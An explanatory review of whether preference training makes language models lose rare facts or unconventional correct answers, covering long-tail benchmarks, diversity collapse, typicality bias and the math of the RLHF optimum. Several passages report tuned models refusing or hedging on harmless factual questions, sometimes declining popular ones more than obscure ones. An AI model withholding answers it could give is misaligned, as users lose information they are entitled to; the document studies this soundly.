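# Do preference-trained language models lose accuracy on rare facts and unconventional correct answers?

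## Preference training, rare facts and what would count as a loss

Preference training is a late stage in building a chatbot. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then show it examples of good answers, and then adjust it using judgements about which of several answers is better. That last step did much to turn language models into products people wanted to use. But a model that moves toward the answers people like could also lose some correct answers that are little known or unconventional.

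Few texts give the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a fully trained chatbot, for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose the raw model, before any training on answers, is asked the same question ten times and gives 1 January five times, the true date twice, and three other dates once each. Preference training could turn all ten replies into 1 January. A user who reads only the most frequent answer would notice no change, but a user willing to check all ten would no longer find the true date. The training could also make the true date the most frequent answer, or replace all ten replies with "I don't know". It cannot make the most frequent answer wrong, because that answer was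 already wrong. That kind of damage can appear only on questions where the raw model's most frequent answer was right, perhaps narrowly.

### From raw text to a chatbot

A base model has been pretrained to predict how a text continues, but it has not yet been trained to reply. In an example from Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and ends in what look like scraps of a web page about dates. The output contains the correct fact but does not resemble an answer.

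Other facts are missing or unreliable before preference training begins. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the rate of false answers to be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. So a chatbot's mistake about an obscure person is not by itself evidence against preference training.

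Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, teaches the base model to reply to prompts by training it to imitate example answers. Developers wrap every conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly ten thousand examples. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an unusually well-documented recipe built on Llama 3.1, used about 940,000. Other models wrote many of those answers, so SFT may well change which facts a model gives in addition to how it phrases them.

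Preference training usually starts from the SFT model. A rater, either a person or another model, sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks the best one. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored four answers per prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the developers paired the answer that had the highest average score with one that scored lower. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the winning answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, and all of them may be false. The answers about Kalai's birthday are probably all false, and a rater who doesn't know the date and sees 1 January next to 15 June can judge them by little except tone and format.

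Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these comparisons in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score, to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the one that preference training started from, because the language model would otherwise drift toward text that the reward model overrates. The theory section covers how the score and penalty together affect unusual answers. It also covers typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text among equally correct answers.

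Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The pair doesn't determine what happens to the probability of a third answer, such as one with a correct date that neither answer in the pair contained.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often follows preference training but is a separate method. A program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is correct. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with RLVR on about 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions that a program can check, such as how many paragraphs to write. None of these prompts test recall of facts about obscure people, so any effect RLVR had on that recall was a side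 effect.

Post-training means all training after pretraining, and the order given here is simplified. DeepSeek's R1 went through two rounds of imitation and two of reinforcement learning, and the last round combined rewards for checked answers with preference rewards. According to the RLHF Book, leading models were going through many such rounds by 2026.

### Scarce facts and outnumbered answers

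A rare fact, also called a long-tail fact, is a fact about a subject that seldom appears in training text. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail. Their examples include rare diseases, local statutes and holidays in Sub-Saharan Africa.

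An unconventional correct answer is one that the base model gives low probability because most text says or does something else. It need not be obscure. Good reference works explain that the Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon, but many people have written that it is. A valid proof by a method that textbooks don't use is also an unconventional correct answer.

Rare facts and unconventional correct answers face different obstacles. Kalai's true birthday competes with 364 other dates, none of which has much support, while the truth about the Great Wall competes with one popular falsehood. Most raters won't know the birthday, but they may be confidently mistaken about the Wall, or they may know the correction, since debunkings are popular too. "I don't know" is a good reply to a question about a stranger's birthday but a poor one to a question that an encyclopaedia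 can answer. Evidence about one kind of answer is therefore a poor guide to the other.

A model can still store a fact that is rare in text. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage it came from, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25–33% of them. Storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, while recall often differed by more than 25%. The study did not compare models before and after each training stage, so it cannot show whether any one stage causes the recall failures.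 But it makes the worry about preference training more plausible, because a stage that adds few facts could still make stored ones easier or harder to reach.

### Three outcomes that one score confuses

Top-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's most probable or most frequent answer is correct. Coverage, which papers call pass@k, is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples. Abstention means declining to answer. The made-up figures below show a model before preference training and three possible outcomes afterward, on 100 questions with ten samples each.

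| | Top answer correct | Top answer wrong | Declined | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40 | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| After: some true answers lose first place | 30 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| After: some true answers vanish from the samples | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| After: the model often declines | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

A benchmark that grades one answer per question would give scores of 40, 30, 40 and 30. It would miss the vanished answers, and it would give the same 30 to a model that now gets ten more questions wrong and to one that has halved its false answers. Coverage alone would be 70, 70, 50 and 50, which hides the loss of first place. Even the two scores together can mislead unless refusals are counted too, because a model with both kinds of damage and no refusals would score 30 and 50, the same as the cautious model.

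Answers vanish because of sharpening, which makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones less probable without changing their order. Taken far enough, sharpening becomes diversity collapse, in which the model gives nearly the same answer every time. A true answer in second place then rarely appears, but if the true answer is in first place, a single sample is more likely to be right.

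A model can score much higher with many tries at a problem than with one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one answer per problem, the base model got about 56% right and the post-trained reasoning version got 93%. With sixteen tries per problem, every model they tested reached 94–97%. Most of what post-training added was therefore reliability, though the single-answer scores alone would suggest a huge gain in ability.

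Repeated sampling finds correct answers less reliably for facts than for school mathematics, and even a large sample can miss an answer the model contains. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. All three models in the study were post-trained, so the results don't show whether their base models would have produced the missing answers.

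Badhe and colleagues write that RLHF makes models hedge or decline on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for being wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks keep models guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Both pressures can exist, but this grading also distorts the evidence for Badhe and colleagues' claim, because a refusal and a false answer both score zero. Whether a model declines the right questions depends on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right (see the section on calibration below).

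### Which stage to blame

Developers often publish a base version of a model and an "instruct" version meant for conversation. If the instruct version does worse on rare facts, the cause might be SFT, preference training, RLVR if there was any, or the prompt format. Testers tend to give the base version bare text and the instruct version a chat template. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested OLMo 2 this way, so its step from base to SFT changes both the weights and the format, while its later steps change only the weights.

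Format has a large effect on how varied a model's answers are. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruct models the same tasks with and without the full template, leaving the weights unchanged. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the template made all five models' answers more alike. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average distance in meaning between answers to the same question fell from 0.43 to 0.22. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly offered rivers and weavers with the template, and added mirrors, architects and shadows without it. Neither experiment counted correct answers, so the loss of variety may or may not mean a loss of coverage.

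Accuracy seems less sensitive to format. Yun and colleagues found that matching the format in training and testing made only a marginal difference on knowledge-heavy tests. But Lambert and colleagues attributed many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models repeating themselves or not following the expected answer format, failures that a grader can easily mistake for a lack of knowledge.

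SFT may also be responsible for much of the loss in variety. In the reasoning line of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, and DPO removed only another 4%. Comparing only the base and finished models could therefore lead someone to blame preference training for a loss that came mostly from SFT. In the general-purpose line, which had different training data, SFT accounted for 38% and DPO for 23%. The effect of a preference stage therefore depends on its data and on the model it starts from, and a result from one recipe may not carry over to another.

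Comparing the same model immediately before and after preference training isolates the effect of that stage, provided both checkpoints get the same questions, template and sampling settings. Lambert and colleagues made this possible by releasing a checkpoint after each training stage at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The comparison should use the SFT and DPO checkpoints rather than the final model, which has also been through RLVR.

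Even a comparison of that pair can mislead. Lambert and colleagues chose their preference data by average score on a set of benchmarks that included PopQA, a test of little-known subjects, so a recipe that badly hurt accuracy on rare facts was less likely to be released. Results also vary by chance. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 across the benchmarks. A preference stage also adds new text, much of it written by other models, along with new judgements. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to train a copy of the SFT model to imitate only the preferred answers, then compare it with the preference-trained model.

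## Long-tail studies: how accuracy falls as facts get rarer

Language models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones, and base models already show this gap. Researchers established it in 2022 and 2023, mostly by testing models without preference training.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity would be the number of pretraining documents that state it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) approximated this by counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then tested BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of base models with public pretraining text, on two large sets of general-knowledge questions.

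On TriviaQA, one of those sets, the largest BLOOM model got about 25% of questions right when around ten documents mentioned both names. It got more than 55% right when around ten thousand documents did.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, it did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones. Human annotators who had the text showed the same pattern. So the models did worse on the rare questions without the passage because they could not supply the facts, not because the questions were harder.

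Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions and trained a second model on the rest. The deletion removed about 30% of the text, which made the second model slightly worse overall. It was much worse on questions that many documents had originally covered, but the deletion made little difference on questions that few documents had covered, because both models did badly on those. Neither model had any post-training, so preference training cannot explain the result.

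The document count is a rough measure. When the researchers read 300 of the documents counted as relevant, 33% had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had something useful, and the rest had nothing relevant. They also dropped questions with no matching documents, because a count of zero most likely meant that a name had not been recognised. That was sensible, but it may have removed some of the rarest facts.

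### Popularity as a substitute

Counting documents takes a lot of computation, and outsiders can't do it when a developer keeps its pretraining text private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead measured a subject's popularity by monthly visits to its Wikipedia page. They built a new question set, PopQA, because existing ones leaned heavily toward popular subjects. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database of statements such as who directed a film, and turned them into about 14,000 questions. The questions covered 16 relationships, such as author, occupation or country, each with its own fixed wording.

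The researchers tested eight base models and two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained. GPT-3 answered 35% of questions correctly overall, and the largest base model, GPT-Neo 20B, answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, the newer GPT-3 version scored 19% and GPT-Neo 20B scored 16%, so most of GPT-3's advantage came from better-known subjects. This pattern can't be attributed to preference training, because GPT-3 was also much larger, had different pretraining text and received no solved examples, while the base models received fifteen.

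Page views have a more basic weakness as a measure of rarity, because they show how many people look up a subject rather than how often the training text states a particular fact about it. An obscure detail about a famous person therefore counts as popular. Kandpal and colleagues found that this matters most for the rarest facts. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number mentioning the subject alone did not predict accuracy.

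The answers to some questions about obscure subjects are also easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and hardly varied with popularity, probably because names suggest the country. When asked about colours, models often gave the most common answer, such as red. A test with many such questions will understate the gap in accuracy between popular and obscure subjects.

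The two studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models help. Mallen and colleagues saw little gain on unpopular subjects. A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got 15% of the least popular questions right, and the 20-billion version got 16%. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with size even on rare facts, but so slowly that matching people would take about a quadrillion parameters according to their introduction, or more than a quintillion according to a later section. The largest BLOOM model had 176 billion. That extrapolation has proved a poor guide to what models can store, since Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts they tested.

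### Head-to-Tail and the effect of instruction tuning

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on training because it also let models decline to answer and compared some base models with fine-tuned versions. Its 18,171 questions cover films, books, academia and general subjects.

*Head-to-Tail* measures popularity by votes on the film site IMDb, ratings on the book site Goodreads, citations of papers, the number of works a scholar has written, and the number of statements about a subject in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues ranked the subjects by popularity and divided each list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For film and television, 767 titles were in the head and more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the titles, were in the tail.

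These measures capture different things. A vote count reflects audience size, but a publication count reflects productivity, so a prolific scholar with few readers can be placed in the head group. A DBpedia count partly reflects how thoroughly volunteers have documented a subject. Like page views, they all describe the subject rather than the particular fact.

Sun and colleagues asked for brief answers and told the models to reply "unsure" when not confident. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of head questions, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. LLaMA-33B, a base model from Meta, got 26.0%, 19.8% and 8.8%. In the tail, LLaMA-33B gave wrong answers to 88.6% of questions and GPT-4 to only 15.9%, because GPT-4 usually declined to answer. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were responsible, but they had no base version of GPT-4 to test this.

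A question about a rare fact can also have a well-known wrong answer. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods.

Sun and colleagues could compare the base and fine-tuned versions of four models. The table gives percentages of questions, and refusals are the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

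| Model | Head: correct | Tail: correct | Tail: wrong | Tail: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 19.0 | 5.4 | 84.8 | 9.8 |
| Vicuna-7B (tuned) | 16.2 | 4.3 | 85.0 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA-13B (base) | 22.0 | 6.3 | 91.9 | 1.8 |
| Vicuna-13B (tuned) | 14.0 | 4.7 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Falcon-7B (base) | 14.5 | 4.8 | 62.0 | 33.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct-7B (tuned) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 56.7 | 39.9 |
| Falcon-40B (base) | 16.2 | 4.9 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
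| Falcon-Instruct-40B (tuned) | 16.7 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 60.9 |

Instruction tuning did not increase these models' knowledge by this measure. Sun and colleagues concluded that the tuned versions were less accurate because tuning had made them more cautious. However, tuning did not lower Falcon-40B's overall accuracy, which was 10.8% both before and after.

Refusals are a good explanation for Vicuna-13B's loss of accuracy in the tail, but they were poorly targeted. The model declined 31% of questions about the most popular subjects, compared with 25.3% in the tail. Among the tail questions that the models attempted, LLaMA-13B got 6.4% right and Vicuna-13B got 6.3%. Vicuna's share should have been higher if it had mainly declined questions it would have got wrong. Extra refusals cannot explain the whole loss for Vicuna-7B, because it declined 0.9 percentage points more of the tail questions than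 LLaMA-7B did but got 1.1 points fewer right.

It is also hard to say whether tuning hurt accuracy on rare facts more than on common ones. Vicuna-13B lost 8 percentage points in the head and only 1.6 in the tail, but its tail accuracy was much lower to begin with. Three of the four models lost a larger share of their starting accuracy in the tail than in the head. The exception was Vicuna-13B, which lost a larger share in the head.

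None of this is evidence about preference training, because Vicuna and Falcon-Instruct were fine-tuned with SFT alone. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits, including refusals, but it would have done so through imitation.

The prompt can also affect these scores. The standard prompt contained one solved example on an unrelated subject. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with an example of the same type as the question, ChatGPT's accuracy in the tail rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and its wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%. Tail accuracy changed more than in any of the four comparisons above, without any training. ChatGPT evidently had some rare facts that it did not give under the standard prompt.

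### Deployed models in 2026

Recent models still do worse on obscure subjects than on popular ones, but the gap now takes more than one form. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they could about a subject as short statements, or to return an empty list if they had no information about it. The researchers compared the statements with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to twenty web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that its statements cover.

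To test the effect of popularity, one study sorted subjects into three groups by the number of Wikidata statements about them and sampled 200 from each.

| | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: recall | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4: precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2: recall | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2: precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
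| Llama 4 Scout: recall | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout: precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects, but the sources supported a smaller share of what it wrote. It may not have made more mistakes about these subjects, though. In the main experiment, the sources contradicted only 4.7% of its statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 28.2%. Twenty web pages leave out a lot about a famous subject, so true statements about it may go unsupported more often. The prompt also suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which would lead a model to include finer details about the popular ones. The decline in support is also small for a sample of 500 statements per group, particularly between the middle and top groups.

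Even the least popular group leaves out the most obscure subjects, because Giordano and Razniewski required every subject to have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. A local official with no Wikipedia article, for example, would be excluded. The least popular group contains 62% of their subjects, and the most popular group contains 5%.

The same study shows that a model's recall depends heavily on how readily it answers. With the same weights and the same stored facts, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2% of the facts at low reasoning effort and 30.6% at high effort, while its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for only 15 at high effort.

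GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety post-training may be the reason. This is plausible because developers have reasons to discourage models from inventing claims about people, but checking it would require the base version of GPT-5.4.

Scores on short-answer tests of obscure facts have risen rapidly. In 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from commercially important fields (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a refusal doesn't change the score, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. At launch, leading models scored only slightly above zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a later ranking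 with 33. In the most recent ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Accuracy has risen too, so refusals alone do not explain the gains. GPT-5.5 led the earlier ranking on accuracy with 57% and had an index of 20, which implies that about 37% of its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the latest ranking with 68% and an index of 46, which implies about 22% wrong. Of the 15-point difference in wrong answers, 11 points correspond to more right answers and 4 to more refusals or other replies counted as neither right nor wrong.

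AA-Omniscience does not sort its questions by popularity, so it cannot show how steeply accuracy falls as facts get rarer. It also tests models only after post-training, so it cannot show whether post-training raised or lowered their accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, which would be a gain if its base version scored 60% and a loss if it scored 75%. High scores do show that extensive post-training need not leave a model ignorant of obscure facts, but it could still have reduced accuracy if better pretraining made up for the loss. A low score would likewise not show which stage was responsible. Comparing PopQA scores at each training stage can give better evidence of this, and the section on released checkpoints covers those comparisons.

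### The claim of an "alignment tax" on rare knowledge

Badhe and colleagues nevertheless state in their survey that RLHF imposes an "alignment tax" on long-tail knowledge. They argue that it makes models hedge on obscure questions. They also argue that it leads to generic answers that omit rare details, because reward-model training data leans toward common subjects. They add that heavy instruction tuning can worsen calibration on long-tail facts and lead models to refuse harmless but obscure questions. They give no figures for these claims, and they describe pretraining as the main cause of failures on rare knowledge.

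Their argument rests on seven cited works, none of which compares accuracy on rare and common facts before and after preference training. Two measured the effect of RLHF on standard language tests, but neither sorted questions by how rare the facts were. Ouyang and colleagues, who introduced InstructGPT, found losses on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation, and reduced them by mixing pretraining text back into the training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, found that RLHF improved their larger models on almost all such tests.

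The survey cites Kirk and colleagues for the claim about generic answers. They found that RLHF made a model's outputs less varied than SFT did, but they studied summaries and general instructions, where less variety doesn't necessarily mean fewer true facts. Xiao and colleagues showed mathematically that RLHF can almost entirely erase the preferences of a minority of raters, which is a result about tastes rather than facts. Casper and colleagues wrote a broad survey of RLHF's problems.

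The claims about calibration and refusals have even less support. Lin and colleagues measured how much RLHF reduced a model's performance on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation, and tested ways to limit the loss. Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA to imitate answers written by GPT-4 and mostly judged how helpful the resulting models were. Neither study measured calibration on rare facts. Badhe and colleagues extrapolate an alignment tax on rare knowledge from losses that other researchers measured on other tasks, though they may still be right.

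## Theory and rater data: why preference training might favour familiar answers

Theory also gives a direct reason to expect preference training to make a model lose some rare knowledge. An exact formula describes what RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly. If raters rate familiar text slightly higher, the formula implies that common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, whether or not they are true. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the raters' bias, which has proved hard to measure.

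### The optimum of RLHF

The penalty that RLHF subtracts from the reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, multiplied by β, a number that developers choose. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training therefore tries to maximise this quantity:

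> average of [reward − β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability)]

A large β keeps the new model close to the reference model, while a small β lets it pursue reward more freely.

To find the maximum, take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(reward ÷ β), and divide by a constant Z that makes the results add up to one:

> target probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

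Solving this for the reward and substituting it into the first expression makes the reference probabilities cancel. What remains is:

> β × log Z − β × average of log(new probability ÷ target probability)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the target, which is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore the target.

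Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior belief that the reward updates. They point out that maximising reward without a KL penalty collapses the model's output. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. That guarantee is weak, because an answer with positive probability may still never appear in a thousand samples.

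Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and shows that the ratio of their new probabilities is their old ratio multiplied by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers earn the same reward, their ratio doesn't change, whatever the value of β. If the rarer answer was half as likely as the other before training, it is still half as likely afterward.

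But small differences in reward can have enormous effects. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better-rewarded answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. So RLHF has no built-in preference for common answers over equally rewarded rare ones, but even a slight tendency to reward familiar text more could have a large effect.

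### Adding a taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have such a tendency, which they call typicality bias. They base the idea on psychology. People tend to like things they have met before, and text that is easy to process seems truer and better to them. Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how familiar it is, and they assume that reward has this form:

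> reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability) + noise

Here α is the strength of the bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and cancels out.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a factor of exp(α × log(probability) ÷ β), which is the probability raised to the power α ÷ β. If the base model is also the reference model, the two probabilities combine:

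> new probability is proportional to (reference probability)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If there is no bias, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution among answers of equal quality.

The amount of sharpening depends on the penalty as much as on the raters. If α is 0.2, a β of 0.2 gives a γ of 2, and a β of 0.05 gives a γ of 5. A developer who weakens the penalty to get more reward therefore also gets more sharpening from the same raters.

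### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities multiplied the more probable answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

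These values must be converted before they are used in the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 100-token answer, the sum is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, this conversion lowers γ from 6.7 to 1.06, which is hardly any sharpening. For a three-token answer, such as a short name, γ would be 2.9 if raters had the same α for answers that short, but the HelpSteer result doesn't show that they do. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

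Matching the pairs on correctness rules out one alternative explanation but leaves others. A muddled answer is improbable under a base model and unhelpful to a reader, so raters who mark it down aren't necessarily biased. Two answers with the same correctness rating may also differ in how correct they are, particularly on subjects the raters didn't know. Finally, most of a long answer's log-probability comes from its phrasing, and raters could prefer familiar phrasing without preferring a familiar date to an unfamiliar one.

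The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and measured how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. Across five base models, the rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. This test didn't control for correctness, so it would give the same result if raters preferred better answers and better answers were more probable. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that part of the result doesn't reflect human preferences.

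If post-training increases a model's preference for predictable text, using that model to rate answers for the next one could make the bias grow with each generation. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training increases this preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each training stage, they showed the model 200 pairs of short stories and recorded the probability it gave to each story being the better one. With length held fixed, OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by 2 or 3 percentage points in an average pair, while Zephyr's estimates slightly favoured the less predictable story at every stage. In both families, any measured increase in the preference for predictable stories after training was less than one point, but the study used only ten writing prompts and can't rule out an increase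 of 2.7 points in an average pair.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how predictable the models' own stories were, scoring each family's stories with the other family's base model. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token than its base model's after SFT, and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, SFT caused all of the shift toward predictable writing and DPO slightly reversed it, which is hard to reconcile with a strong typicality bias in the preference data. But the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT ones when scored by each family's own final model, so DPO may have moved the writing toward text typical of that family rather than toward ordinary text. Stories have no correct answers, however, and larger models may behave differently.

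A bias towards familiar answers can also come from the reward model, even if the raters are impartial. Reward models are usually built from language models, which have already learned which words are common. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to single tokens with how often the words occur in English. Common words scored higher in all ten models when the prompt used the word "best", in eight when it used "greatest" and in seven when it used "worst". The effect remained after adjusting for sentiment, a possible confounder because positive words are generally more common. Since names are words too, a reward model with this bias might score a famous name above an obscure one for reasons unrelated to correctness.

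### A worked example

Suppose a reference model gives a common falsehood a probability of 0.6, a rare truth 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.1. Suppose also that the raters can't tell which is true, so all three have equal true quality, and that γ is 3. The new probabilities are the cubes of the old ones (0.216, 0.027 and 0.001), each divided by their total of 0.244.

| | Probability before | Probability after | Appears in ten samples, before | Appears in ten samples, after |
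|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehood | 0.6 | 0.885 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Rare truth | 0.3 | 0.111 | 97% | 69% |
| Another wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.004 | 65% | 4% |

The most probable answer is false both before and after training, so top-answer accuracy doesn't change. But the chance that ten samples all miss the true answer rises from 3% to 31%. If the true answer had been the third one instead, training would have reduced its probability to almost zero.

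The rare truth becomes as probable as the falsehood when its advantage in true quality offsets the falsehood's higher initial probability. Without typicality bias, the falsehood starts out twice as probable, so the truth needs an advantage of β ln 2, or about 0.69β. With γ at 3, the factor of 2 becomes 2³, or 8, and the required advantage rises to β ln 8, or about 2.08β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case without the bias in a small simulation. They calculated that a less probable but better-rewarded answer would overtake its rival when β fell below 0.132, and in the simulation it did so at a β between 0.15 and 0.10.

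Even the larger advantage may be small. Reward models usually convert the difference in reward between two answers into the chance that a rater picks the higher-reward one, so no difference means 50% and a difference of 1 means 73%. With β at 0.1, the true answer would match the familiar one if raters who judged on quality alone picked it 55% of the time. Without the bias, 52% would be enough. Raters who often recognise the truth could therefore easily overcome a typicality bias of this strength. The risk is greatest on questions where they can't recognise it.

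Sharpening helps when the truth is already the most likely answer. If the truth starts at a probability of 0.6 and the falsehood at 0.3, the same calculation raises the truth to 0.885. This improves accuracy for a user who asks once, but makes little difference to someone who draws ten samples and would almost certainly see the truth either way. Whether sharpening raises or lowers single-sample accuracy across a whole benchmark depends on how often the reference model's most likely answer is right. That answer is usually right on popular subjects but often wrong on rare facts.

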